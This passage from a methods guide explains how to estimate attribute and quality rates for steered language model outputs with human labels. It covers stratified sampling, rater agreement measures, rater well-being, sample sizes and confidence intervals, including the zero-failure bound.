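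In some studies, raters choose between two texts instead, as in the image preference survey. For *DExperts* (2021), three people compared each pair of continuations and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical. Separate questions are better than one overall preference, but comparisons don't measure how often a model's texts have the attribute, because the text chosen as less toxic can still be toxic. Welbl and colleagues note that comparisons can also magnify small differences between harmless texts.

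Evaluators should record the attribute and quality answers for each output together, because separate totals don't show how many outputs have both the attribute and good quality. If 80% of outputs have the attribute and 80% are fluent, the share with both could be from 60% to 80%.

Extra labels at the highest scores are useful because errors of the steering classifier should gather there. Suppose a fifth of the steered outputs score above 0.99. The developer labels 100 of these and finds the attribute in 40, then labels 100 of the rest and finds it in 90. The raw share is 130 of 200, or 65%, but it counts the high scorers too heavily. The weighted estimate is

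0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%

The labels also show that the highest-scoring outputs are the worst. A random sample of 200 would have shown this less clearly, because it would have included only about 40 high scorers. If the automatic labels include a rare category, extra human labels can go to outputs in that category too. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sampled texts for its human check in this way, so that those its judge had labeled corrupted were well represented.

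When the extra texts are likely to be toxic, reading them also affects the raters. Welbl and colleagues limited texts with toxicity scores above 0.5 to 30% of the sample, let raters decline the work and surveyed them during it. About 62% of raters still reported at least once that the task affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

Raw agreement between raters can be misleading when most outputs have the attribute. Two raters who each said yes to a random 90% of outputs would agree on 82% of them by chance. In *Steering Without Breaking*, the two annotators agreed about topic 95% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.43. Welbl and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for toxicity ratings and got 0.49 for the unsteered model and 0.48 across all models. Steering apparently didn't make the texts harder to judge,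 but raters often disagreed about what was toxic. When agreement is this low, a developer should report how the attribute rate changes under a stricter rule, such as requiring all three raters to say yes.

### How many labels

If raters find the attribute in 170 of 200 random outputs, the estimate is 85%. Its 95% interval is about

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200)

or 5 points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels. Comparing two strengths is harder, because both estimates are uncertain. With 200 labels each, rates of 85% and 80% differ by 5 points, give or take 7, so the study couldn't show that the attribute rate had fallen.

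The 200 labeled outputs must be distinct, and preferably come from separate prompts. Three ratings of one text improve its label, but the text still counts as one output. *From Geometry to Behavior* handled this correctly by averaging 1,318 ratings into scores for 90 items before calculating any correlations. Ten prompts with 20 outputs each provide less information than 200 prompts with one output each, because outputs from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

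Adding a judge's labels to the same human labels can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of 10,000 steered outputs. People also label 200 of these and find the attribute in 170, while the judge accepts 180. The judge therefore overestimates the rate by 5 points on this sample, which lowers the estimate from 90% to 85%. If the judge and people disagree on only 14 of the 200, the interval is a little under 4 points either way, compared with 5 from the human labels alone. This correction doesn't need separate values of Se and Sp, but it works only for outputs steered in the same way as the labelled ones.

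If the raters find no failures, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of zero width, which is wrong. If the failure rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures in n random outputs is (1 − f)^n, which drops below 5% once f exceeds about 3/n. After 200 flawless outputs, the failure rate could still be 1.5%, or 15,000 failures in a million outputs. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 labelled outputs with no failures.
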